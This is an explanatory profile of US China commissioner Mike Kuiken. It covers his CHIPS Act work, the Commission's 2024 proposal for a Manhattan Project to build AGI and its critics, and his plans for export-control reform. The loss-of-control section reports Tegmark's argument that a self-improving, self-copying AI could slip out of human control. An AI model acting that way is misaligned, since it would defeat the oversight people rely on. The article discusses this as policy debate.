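# Mike Kuiken on US–China AI competition and a Manhattan Project for AGI

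## From the Senate and the CHIPS Act to the China commission

Mike Kuiken is an American national security specialist who spent nearly 23 years on the staff of the United States Senate. He is now vice chair of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. In the Senate he worked on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, under which the federal government pays companies to make semiconductors in the United States. At the Commission he worked with two colleagues on its top recommendation of 2024, a Manhattan Project-style program to build artificial general intelligence. He has since argued for a stronger system of export controls.

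In 2024 the Commission used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that matches or exceeds humans across all cognitive domains. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls ban the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. The controls that matter most to AI cover advanced chips and the tools for making them, because a country that cannot buy or make such chips will be short of compute.

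Kuiken began his career in the summer of 2001 on the staff of Carl Levin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, according to the Clements Center's *The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission at 25* (2026). He then spent more than 12 years on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the annual defence policy act. After that, he was national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, for more than five years. He was also a "Gang of Eight" staffer, an aide to one of the eight members of Congress whom the executive branch briefs on its most secret intelligence work. By the time Kuiken left the Senate in May 2024, Schumer had already appointed him to the Commission, according to Axios's *Schumer loses longtime national security adviser* (2024).

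### What the Commission does

Congress created the Commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating permanent normal trade relations with China and China's entry into the World Trade Organization. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview about the 2025 annual report, Kuiken said Congress approved the trade measures but wanted someone to monitor both China and the executive branch. The Commission's formal mandate is to report every year on what the economic relationship with China means for US national security, and to recommend laws and administrative action where appropriate.

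The Democratic and Republican leaders in each chamber of Congress each appoint three of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's twelve members for two-year terms, so winning an election does not give either party control. Schumer reappointed Kuiken for a term that runs to the end of 2027, according to the Commission's profile *Michael Kuiken*. Randall Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defense whom Senate Republican leader John Thune reappointed, chairs the Commission for the 2026 report cycle.

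In a normal year the commissioners hold six hearings, each with one Republican and one Democratic co-chair, and meet officials and military leaders. The staff do the research, mostly from public sources, for a report of about 800 pages with a list of recommendations, some of which may go to Congress in a classified annex. Leland Miller, a commissioner who runs a firm that analyses the Chinese economy, told ChinaTalk that staff commonly push back when they think the evidence doesn't support a commissioner's point. Kuiken, who had spent years reading highly classified intelligence for Schumer, said he marked at least five or ten sections of the first draft report he read to ask where on earth the staff had found the material.

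The Commission cannot make law, fund programs or give orders to agencies, so its recommendations take effect only if Congress legislates or officials act on them under powers they already have. This sometimes happens. Kuiken traces the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal dealings with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, to an idea from the Commission, and Congress included a version of it in the defence act it passed in December 2025.

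Kuiken says people who work in Congress deal all day with "the alligators closest to the boat", a phrase he picked up from Tom Goffus, a colleague at Armed Services. He thinks the Commission should look at the horizon or past it, at matters that have not yet made headlines, and teach Congress enough to understand them. The drawback of dividing the work this way is that the people who look furthest ahead don't have to find the votes or the money. Kuiken did have to find them when he worked in Schumer's office, and the history of the CHIPS and Science Act shows how much of a long-range idea can be lost before it reaches a budget.

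### From the Endless Frontier Act to the CHIPS and Science Act

The law started as a proposal about research, and chip factories came later. In a 2022 Senate speech, Schumer said he had approached Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, in 2019 after the two talked in the gym about investing in science (Congressional Record, *CHIPS Act of 2022*, 2022). Kuiken dates the early work to 2018 and 2019. The two senators named their bill the Endless Frontier Act after *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a report that Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of scientific research, wrote for President Truman.

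The centrepiece was a new technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities. The 2021 version would have authorised $100 billion for it over five years, according to Roll Call's *How the chips plus bill grew by nearly 1000 pages* (2022). The bill's official title, in the Congressional Record's *Endless Frontier Act* (2021), also covers regional technology hubs and a program to make critical supply chains more resilient. Kuiken describes the act as a $100 billion investment in innovation. He argues that the United States has relied for 80 years on research it funded during the Second World War, and that it must now fund research again because China has built a manufacturing base that America can counter only by inventing things.

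He also recalls that when he and his colleagues pressed companies about their supply chains in those early debates, industry "pushed back hard" and did not want to share what it knew. He still cites that experience to explain why he wants export control officials to work more closely with the intelligence agencies.

In 2020, Schumer and Young joined John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in pushing for federal incentives for chipmakers in the annual defence act. Congress authorised the incentives but did not fund them. An authorisation is a law that sets up a program and specifies how much Congress may later spend on it, but the money comes only through an appropriation law. An agency can have an authorisation for years and receive little of the authorised amount.

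Schumer became majority leader in January 2021 and a month later told the relevant committees to draft a package on competition with China, with the Endless Frontier Act as its core. The package became the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act. It drew on legislation from six committees, and the Senate spent three weeks on it and considered more than 20 amendments, as Schumer recounted in the Congressional Record (2021). The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 32 on 8 June 2021. This time the bill included actual funding for chips, $52 billion in emergency appropriations, according to NY CREATES's *Schumer Announces Senate Passage of U.S. Innovation and Competition Act*.

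The Senate bill then stalled for a year. Gerry Petrella, who was Schumer's policy director, explained why in Statecraft's *How to Pass the CHIPS and Science Act*. House Democrats had no real input into the Senate bill and passed their own. Near the end of 2021, Schumer's office threatened to attach the Senate version to the annual defence act. Senate Republicans and House Democrats both disliked that, and Schumer's office used the threat to win a promise of a formal conference, a joint committee of the two chambers that Congress now rarely uses. The conference held its public meetings but made no progress. Meanwhile, Republicans were using the bill as leverage against a separate Democratic spending package.

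By June 2022 Democrats feared the bill would fail. Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reports that Schumer gathered about 13 of the Democratic negotiators and asked them to commit to calling ten well-known chief executives, who might persuade Republicans. Intel announced that it would postpone its first Ohio plant because the bill had not passed. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, then halted the negotiations.

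Shrinking the bill saved it. The two sides kept the chip subsidies and the science provisions, but gave up on trade and on the immigration and research restrictions that House Democrats would not accept. Petrella calls the result the "lowest common denominator". Even the science provisions were in doubt for a while, but Roll Call reported that a handful of senators, including Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, refused to back subsidies for chipmakers without them. The Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act on 27 July 2022 by 64 votes to 33. The House followed the next day by 243 to 187, and President Biden signed it on 9 August.

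### What Congress paid for

The $280 billion usually cited for the act combines several kinds of money. Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS* gives the amounts for the chip portion, and Statecraft gives the total and the value of the tax credit. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

| Part of the act | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for chip factories in the US | $39 billion | Appropriated |
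| Chip research and workforce training | $13 billion | Appropriated |
| 25 per cent tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing | About $24 billion | Tax relief, with no yearly vote |
| Science agencies, technology hubs and the rest | About $200 billion | Almost all authorised only |

The part of the CHIPS Act that came from the Endless Frontier Act was the part without guaranteed money, and it had also shrunk. Congress authorised $81 billion for the NSF over five years, but only about $20 billion of that was for the new technology directorate, a fifth of the sum in the 2021 bill.

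The shortfall began in the first year. Politico (2024) reported that funding for 2023 fell below the authorised level for some of the act's programs, and that groups such as the Federation of American Scientists were lobbying Congress for more. The gap then widened, as the NSF's authorised budget rose from about $12 billion in 2023 to nearly $18 billion in 2026 while its actual budget stayed between roughly $9 billion and $10 billion a year. Over those four years the NSF received less than $40 billion of the $62 billion authorised. Its budget had been close to $9 billion before the act, so hardly any of the authorised growth had arrived by 2026.

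The chip half fared much better. Kei Koizumi, a White House science official under Biden, said in The Wire China's *Kei Koizumi on the U.S.-China AI Competition* that the administration carried it out "pretty rapidly", though it had to build new offices and procedures to hand out the subsidies. Asked in late 2025 whether the Commission's newer supply-chain ideas would need a large spending bill, Kuiken answered that none of these things "run on fairy dust". He seems to have learned that such plans need funding to work.

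### How much of it was Kuiken's work

In May 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2024) introduced Kuiken as the man who had "led the successful campaign that crafted, negotiated, and secured the passage" of the act. Its current profile describes him, a little more modestly, as the architect of the "legislative strategy". People generally supply or approve their own biographies, so both versions are best read as his own account.

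The strongest support comes from his employer, Schumer, who paid tribute to him on the Senate floor on 2 May 2024. The speech appears in the Congressional Record's *Securing Growth and Robust Leadership in American Aviation Act* (2024) because the Senate was then working on an aviation bill. Schumer said that "Without Mike," the CHIPS Act would never have got done, and that Kuiken had shepherded it "with several other of my staffers" since it was the Endless Frontier Act. But this was a farewell speech, and Schumer is generous with credit in these. In March 2023 he had told the Senate that the same law would not have happened without Petrella.

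Petrella's interview is the fullest inside account of the negotiation, and it doesn't mention Kuiken. That is little evidence against Kuiken's involvement, since the interviewer was asking Petrella about his own work. But Petrella insists that the committees wrote most of the text and that leaders' offices "don't write bills out of thin air", which makes it less likely that the bill had a single architect in Schumer's office. Reporters who covered the bill's passage also focused on other people. WTOP's *Bumps, bipartisanship in long fight for semiconductor bill* (2022) describes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, telephoning Republicans after McConnell walked away, and presents Cornyn as a driving force.

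The closest thing to outside confirmation comes from Axios, which named Kuiken a technology policy staffer to watch in the summer of 2023 and cited his work on CHIPS and AI. Together, the evidence supports a senior role from the bill's early days to its passage, but none of these accounts ties a particular decision or clause to him. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the credit for creating the legislation belonged to Schumer and Young.

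### The AI Insight Forums

In 2023 Schumer turned to AI, starting with briefings for all senators, one of them classified. In September he opened the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings where senators met company heads, researchers and critics. Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk came to the first. The second, on 24 October, was about innovation, and its guests included representatives of the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins, academics and labour leaders. Axios (2023) reported that the meetings were meant to form the basis for AI legislation.

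According to his 2024 biography, Kuiken played "a key role in establishing and managing" the forums. Schumer said in his tribute that without Kuiken the Senate would be "nowhere" in preparing for AI in national security. Neither source describes his day-to-day work.

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, Young, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich, published a roadmap for AI policy that drew on the nine forums. It called for the government to work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, and it left the committees to draft the bills. No comprehensive AI law resulted. Schumer's office had achieved much more legislatively on chips, where it had a bill from the start and Congress eventually appropriated money. Kuiken had left the Senate the week before the roadmap came out.

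### Outside roles

Kuiken has since worked for several private organisations, and the dates matter because some of them have a stake in what the Commission recommends. By 10 May 2024, six months before the Commission proposed the AGI program, he was a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public policy institute at Stanford University. His biography from that date adds only that he was "exploring opportunities in the private sector".

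The other roles appear in later records. By 2025 he was an adviser to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to work on technology competition with China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Michael Kuiken* lists that post and advisory work for investment, AI, defence and technology firms. His current profile lists him as managing member of Silver Valley Strategies, where he advises founders, chief executives and investors on geopolitics and on dealing with government. That firm is absent from the May 2024 biography, and its starting date is not public. He also sits on the boards of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group for defence contractors, and the Planetary Science Institute.

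The most direct link is to Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models. On 27 August 2025 it announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, whose first members included Kuiken and another commissioner, Josh Hodges, as Intelligence Community News reported in *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. The council is meant to help the company support the US government and allied democracies, partly by finding uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. The announcement came nine months after the AGI recommendation, so the post cannot explain that proposal unless the relationship began well before it was public. However, the post overlaps with the Commission's reports for 2025 and 2026, in which Kuiken has had a say on chips, compute and Chinese AI while advising a company that competes in the same market.

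## The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

The Commission released its 2024 annual report on 19 November, two weeks after that year's presidential election. The commissioners made 32 recommendations and picked out ten as the most important. In the first of these, they asked Congress to create a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, modeled on the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. All twelve members voted for the report, according to the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), but they voted on it as a whole, so the result doesn't show how strongly each of them supported this recommendation. Kuiken was then an ordinary member in his first year.

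### Contracts and priority orders

One of the Commission's two specific requests to Congress was for money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others", together with broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with them. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, so a company that sells to the government can't be sure of next year's order. Under a multiyear contract, an agency commits to several years of purchases, normally up to five, and must pay the company if it cancels. This suits data centres, which take years to build and pay off, because a company can borrow against the government's commitment to buy.

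The other request was for a DX rating on "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under rules based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, the Pentagon can rate its orders, and a supplier must fill a rated order before an unrated one. DX is the higher of the two ratings, and the Pentagon reserves it for a few programs, such as nuclear missile submarines. A company building a data centre for the AGI program could use the rating to get chips, transformers or cooling equipment ahead of buyers without one.

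A priority rating moves some orders ahead of others but doesn't increase the supply of chips. It also doesn't bind factories in Taiwan, where the most important supplier, TSMC, is based. The report's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), notes that TSMC makes almost all the advanced chips that American companies such as NVIDIA design. The Commission also did not say whose orders would get the rating. If it applied to everything an AI company buys, a few firms would gain a large advantage over all other customers, including some weapons programs.

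The recommendation is only about 130 words long. The Commission gave no budget or deadline and named no agency to run the program. It set no safety tests for the AI and no security rules for the companies, and it didn't say who would own the finished system. The goal is also unclear. The Commission first defined AGI as AI that at least matches humans, but then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which many researchers would call superintelligence. An official drafting a contract would need to know which of the two the government was paying for.

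Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategies. Kuiken later estimated that the program would need $10 billion to $30 billion over a number of years, according to The Washington Times (2025). He was speaking at *Maintaining America's AI Edge* (2025), a public discussion at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

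That is a modest sum for such a project. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* puts the cost of the original Manhattan Project at around $30 billion in today's money, which matches the top of Kuiken's range. But the same article puts the investment promised for Stargate, a private data centre venture involving OpenAI, at $100 billion to $500 billion. Kuiken's upper figure is also below the $39 billion that Congress appropriated for chip factories in 2022.

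### Kuiken's case for it

Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that he had "put this idea on the table" with his fellow commissioners. Late that year he told ChinaTalk that two of them, Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg, had worked on it with him. Sims had served in the first Trump White House, and Helberg was an adviser to the head of the software company Palantir. The Commission published the recommendation as a body, without naming an author.

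In the Axios interview, Kuiken said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that it is critical for the United States to get there first. He argued that China may be further along than Americans think, so they should expect a surprise at any time. He added that they shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them that China has pulled ahead. He concluded that the government should act decisively now.

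The second step has the least support, although it needs the most. Kuiken did not explain what the first mover would gain or how long the advantage would last. Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power, and the USCC chapter makes a similar point about technologies "with first mover advantages". Neither shows that AGI is such a technology. If a rival could copy the system within a year, the advantage of being first might be much smaller than it sounds.

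The argument about surprise is stronger. Kuiken knew the intelligence agencies' work from his Senate years, and he was warning colleagues about Chinese progress before DeepSeek, a company in China, startled American investors in January 2025. He generalized from that episode at the May event. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said, and he wanted Americans to assume the same "at all times".

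No evidence could count against the rule. Under it, good Chinese models show that China is advancing, and poor ones mean that the good ones are hidden. That may be sensible when planning for the worst case, but it doesn't help decide how much to spend. It would justify better intelligence on Chinese laboratories at least as well as a national program to build AGI. The 2024 report includes a recommendation on intelligence warning, but it covers signs that China is preparing for war, such as oil stockpiles and factories switching to military production, and doesn't mention AI.

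Kuiken told Axios that the program would work through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He said that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program "were all contracts with industry".

He is right that companies did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and Grumman built the lunar module. But as the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out, the government planned, scheduled and coordinated both projects, and seldom bought anything off the shelf. The Army directed the bomb project and owned the plants. DuPont worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up the patents.

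By contrast, an AI company in 2024 already had its own models, research staff and paying customers, and it chose its own direction. Schriver, who appeared with Kuiken at the May event, expected the private sector to remain the "lead generator of technological advance". A program on those terms would look more like a large purchasing agreement than the Manhattan Project, and whoever negotiated the contracts would decide who owned the result.

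### Loss of control

The day after the report came out, Max Tegmark called an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). He is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He reasoned that a system better than humans at general problem solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself quickly. Nobody knows how to control such a system or give it reliable goals, and in a race nobody would have time to find out. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for particular uses in industry, science and defence.

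Axios asked Kuiken about the worry over control. He replied that he would rather the United States government had this capability, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said people would have to confront them.

Kuiken's comparison of two governments that might control AGI doesn't address Tegmark's doubt that any government could control it. If Tegmark is right, it makes little difference which country loses control first. Kuiken also didn't say which risks would be serious enough to stop the program, or who would decide.

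It would have been better for him to reply that companies were racing towards AGI anyway, and that a government that pays for the work can attach conditions, such as safety tests before each larger training run. That would give it more control than it had in 2024. But the Commission asked for no such conditions, and when Axios asked whether the race called for more regulation, Schriver said he worried more about being "asleep at the switch" as China surged ahead.

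Tegmark goes too far when he accuses the Commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. The recommendation contains no such claim, because the Commission did not discuss control in it. That omission isn't fraud, though it is serious for a program on this scale.

### The evidence that China was racing

On the day of the report's release, the journalist Garrison Lovely published a detailed criticism in Obsolete, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He searched the 793-page report for evidence of Helberg's claim to Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it.

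The technology chapter supports his account. It covers Chinese AI at length, including the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, subsidies for domestic chips, a national network for pooling computing power, and censorship rules that may hold Chinese models back, but it mentions AGI only in the recommendation. Overall, the chapter concludes that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, compute and AI models, citing evidence that includes an estimate by Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai that Chinese companies were at least two years behind.

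Lovely also listed technical mistakes, which the USCC chapter does contain. It refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model", and says that generative AI models "transmit algorithms into text". The chapter also contains at least one mistake that Lovely didn't list. It says three Chinese cloud companies have 33, 28 and 22 clusters of data centres abroad, but gives the total as 81 instead of 83. These mistakes don't bear directly on whether the country needs an AGI program, but they do suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the pages behind the Commission's top recommendation.

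Kuiken's argument about surprise is the best defence here, because someone who expects China to hide its progress won't demand public proof of it. But the argument only supports preparing for a Chinese race, which doesn't require evidence that one has begun. Helberg makes the stronger claim that it has begun, and that does need evidence.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised a harder problem in a comment that Lovely reprinted. If the United States won the race to AGI by a year or two, other countries would know that AGI is possible and have something to steal or imitate. The United States could use its lead to sabotage Chinese AI or even bomb it, or it could enjoy a year of fast growth and wait for China to catch up. Gwern doubts that it would attack, and asks what the point of winning is if it only waits. Kuiken did not address this in either the Axios or the ChinaTalk interview.

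### Sabotage, spying and private money

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that argues against a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported their warning that such a project could backfire. They expect that a rival would respond if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. It could steal the technology, disrupt the training of models with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, attack the data centres. They think this threat could deter every country from trying for a monopoly, roughly as nuclear weapons deter a first strike. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against Manhattan Project-style super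 intelligent AI race* (2025) also discusses the nuclear comparison.

Schmidt's position is curious because the Special Competitive Studies Project, which he founded and Kuiken has advised, had recommended something close to the Commission's idea two months earlier. Its memo to the incoming president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), called for "moonshot" programs to drive AGI innovation, modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project.

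Kuiken came closest to replying at the May event, when he said some people in Washington always worry about setting off "a nuclear arms race", and that in AI "there basically is one going on right now". If so, private American laboratories are already tempting targets, and a government program would add less danger than the three authors suppose. Sabotage would also be risky for China, since the United States could retaliate. But Beijing would still find it easier to see a bid for dominance in an official race to AGI, which the Commission named after a weapons program, than in a collection of companies selling chatbots.

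Spying is a more immediate problem. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which the company Gladstone AI published in April 2025, describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. If that is true, faster American progress could also speed up China's. Gladstone treats this as a reason for the government to get more involved, since it could help secure the laboratories. That may be a better case for a federal program than Kuiken's, but the Commission put no security measures in its recommendation.

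Others thought the program unnecessary. When Kuiken brought it up on ChinaTalk, the host, Jordan Schneider, told him that "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had done the job without government action. Schneider's point is hard to dispute on funding, since private investors had promised more than Kuiken's estimate. It is weaker on security and on the government's right to use what the companies build, because private investment provides neither. The Commission's text had also left out both.

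### What became of the idea

Congress did not create the program. When Kuiken spoke to Axios in early 2025, legislators were busy with a large budget bill, and the commissioners were still presenting their report to members and officials. In the defence act it passed that December, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study and plan for advanced AI, including AGI, but did not give the committee a program to build anything.

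The Trump administration adopted the Manhattan Project comparison but not the goal of building AGI. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project" in March 2025, as Semafor noted. On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order for the Genesis Mission and likened its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use it to train AI models and agents for research in fields such as energy, materials and biology.

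The Genesis Mission has a lead agency and deadlines, which the Commission's proposal lacked. But its purpose is to speed up science with AI, and the order does not make AGI the target. The president could not appropriate new money for it, so its growth depends on Congress. Its main similarities to the Commission's proposal are the comparison with the Manhattan Project and the reliance on partnerships with companies.

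The Commission moved on to other priorities in 2025. Its list of key recommendations for that year, in USCC's *Recommendations*, begins with a new agency for economic statecraft. It also called for a big government push in quantum technology, which Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes as a sweeping initiative. The public text of the second recommendation mentions only "U.S.-China Advanced Technology Competition" and refers readers to a classified annex. Schneider asked Kuiken, half joking, whether it was another Manhattan Project. Kuiken said he had worked with secrets long enough to answer, "look at the classified annex". The recommendation could concern AGI, but nothing public shows that it does.

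The Commission's 2024 definition of AGI reappeared in March 2026 in the AI glossary of a staff working paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026). By that summer, however, Kuiken was promoting a national data strategy. He described it as the Commission's most important recommendation in an August interview with Reuters, which 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026) relayed in Chinese. The 2026 annual report came out on 18 November with 30 recommendations, ten of them key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), which identified AI, chips and data security as its main themes. The summary of topics in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes the AI stack and China's use of data, but not AGI.

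In late 2025, Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the Commission had been "way ahead of the curve" on AGI. It was ahead of most of Congress, and it acted two months before DeepSeek made Chinese AI front-page news, but it was not ahead of the AI industry. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience. He did so in June 2024, five months before the Commission's report. Kuiken and his colleagues contributed by getting twelve commissioners from both parties to endorse the idea.

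By the autumn of 2026 the discussion had shifted, with some governments and US laboratories moving towards limits on frontier AI, the most capable models. In September heads of state issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". That month, members of Kuiken's own party pressed for talks with Beijing (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). In November, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, as saying that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its systems "any more than we do". The US and China now have a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents, the subject of Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

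These efforts are based on the idea that AI could harm both countries whoever builds it, a possibility Kuiken did not address in his answer to Axios. He does not appear to have commented publicly on any of them. In July 2026 he visited China with a Commission delegation that discussed AI and other subjects with officials, think tanks and companies. His statement afterwards, in ChinaTechNews' *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026), was about making such visits annual. In its 2024 report proposing the AGI program, the Commission had called China's part in AI safety talks "surface-level" and accused Beijing of using the promise of talks on narrow common interests to derail American competition policy.

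## Rebuilding export controls

Kuiken's views on export controls are much more detailed than his case for AGI. His main complaint is that the United States doesn't properly enforce its existing rules, because the offices responsible are scattered across several departments and poorly connected to the intelligence agencies.

Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, made the argument in a May 2025 article for The Wire China, *America’s Digital Iron Curtain Needs an Urgent Overhaul*. They published it under their own names, not as a Commission document. The Trump administration had just withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Kuiken and Schriver thought the export control system needed an overhaul whatever replaced the rule. They wrote that front companies had brought advanced chips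 worth hundreds of millions of dollars into China, and that Russian missiles and drones still contained Western parts.

### The Treasury model

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government set out to stop terrorist groups from moving money through the world's banks. The Treasury created an intelligence office to follow illicit money and tell banks what to look for. Officials imposed billions of dollars in penalties on large banks, including BNP Paribas and HSBC. Banks around the world responded by building systems to verify who their customers were. The government also invested in the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that assesses countries' rules against money laundering and presses countries with weak rules to improve them.

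Kuiken and Schriver want a similar campaign for exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces most export controls, would get more staff and more help from intelligence and law enforcement. It would also punish violations severely enough to make companies overhaul their own checks. A joint task force, which the Commission recommended in 2024, would review existing controls and design new ones. The Treasury would sanction foreign companies that resell banned technology. Kuiken and Schriver also want allies to coordinate as they did through CoCom, the Cold War committee that vetted exports to the Soviet bloc, and to pressure smuggling hubs such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

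The comparison with banking is weaker for small companies. A large international bank needs dollars, so the threat of losing access to the American financial system can deter it wherever it operates. A small trading company that resells servers has much less to lose, and its owners can close it and open another. Jordan Schneider suggested on ChinaTalk that physical goods passing through thousands of small companies might be harder to police than payments between banks. Leland Miller, Kuiken's fellow commissioner, answered by describing how short of resources BIS was, which doesn't settle whether goods are harder to police.

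The comparison works better for the few companies that design advanced chips. They have a lot to lose, but they often don't know where a chip goes after several resales. Kuiken and Schriver therefore want manufacturers to track their products, and point out that a $25 AirTag can track a suitcase around the world. Unlike a traveller, a smuggler would try to remove or fool the tracker, so chipmakers would have to build it into the hardware and make it hard to tamper with.

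### How the system works now

Four departments run most of the offices that Kuiken has in mind.

| Office | Department | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce | Writes most export controls, issues licences and lists foreign companies that need one for US goods |
| Office of Foreign Assets Control | Treasury | Runs financial sanctions |
| Office of Export Control Cooperation | State | Helps other countries build and enforce their own controls |
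| Defense Technology Security Administration | Defense | Reviews licence applications and technology transfers for the Pentagon |

A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to BIS, which consults State, Defense and Energy. If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce takes up the case. A department that still objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet members and finally to the president.

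Kuiken told ChinaTalk that mid-level officials handle export controls and sanctions, which sometimes never reach senior officials, so "everything languishes". This is less true of disputed licences, which have an appeals process with deadlines, than of new rules and enforcement campaigns, which have no deadlines. He said the problem frustrated him so much during the Commission's 2025 hearings and meetings that he decided he and Schriver "didn't go big enough".

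### A single agency for economic statecraft

Economic statecraft means using sanctions, export controls and investment rules for national security. In November 2025, the Commission asked Congress to consider merging the four offices, and others where appropriate, into one "economic statecraft entity". According to the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), its head would report to a single cabinet member or to the president. The entity would be part of the intelligence community and have its own law enforcement powers, with authority comparable to the Treasury's over financial sanctions.

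Kuiken says he and Miller worked on the idea together. All twelve commissioners voted for the report that contains it, according to USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). By then Kuiken was also advising Anthropic, which has publicly supported tighter chip controls. But he and Schriver had published their article three months before the company announced his post.

The Commission meant the agency to deal with much more than chips. It proposed the agency in a chapter on China's ties with Russia, Iran and North Korea. A companion paper, USCC's *China’s Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025), covers how China helps those countries evade sanctions and trade outside the dollar system.

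Kuiken's first reason for the merger is that it would create a "forcing function", meaning somebody would have to make a decision. A senior official in charge of all the tools could push a problem to the top, and wouldn't have to go to the National Security Council every time two departments disagreed.

He also wants export control officials at BIS to be integrated into the intelligence community. He says they have had access to intelligence, which means they get information when they ask for it. Under integration, the agencies would assign people and resources to the officials' needs without waiting for a request. This matters for smuggling, because officials can't ask about a front company that nobody at BIS has noticed. Treasury sanctions officials have had this kind of support since the reforms after 2001.

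This is probably the best part of Kuiken's case, but it doesn't require a new agency. The Commission separately recommended an intelligence unit inside BIS, with analysts from the intelligence agencies, because it expected the merger to take several years.

### Whistleblowers and rented chips

The intelligence unit was part of a package of quicker fixes to BIS, which Miller called "catastrophically under-resourced". He said that in some countries it has one person doing inspections. USCC also asked Congress to make BIS require tracking technology for controlled advanced chips and adopt a stricter "policy of denial" for licences to China. For many items, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refuses a licence but can still grant one.

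Two other ideas in the package are Commission recommendations that Miller defended on ChinaTalk. Neither is in Kuiken and Schriver's article.

One proposal is to pay whistleblowers who report export violations, as the Treasury does for financial crime. Under the Treasury's program, people whose information leads to a large penalty can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. This could work well against chip smuggling, since a salesperson or warehouse manager may know that a shipment's stated destination is false long before an inspector does. It would also cost the government little unless it won a case.

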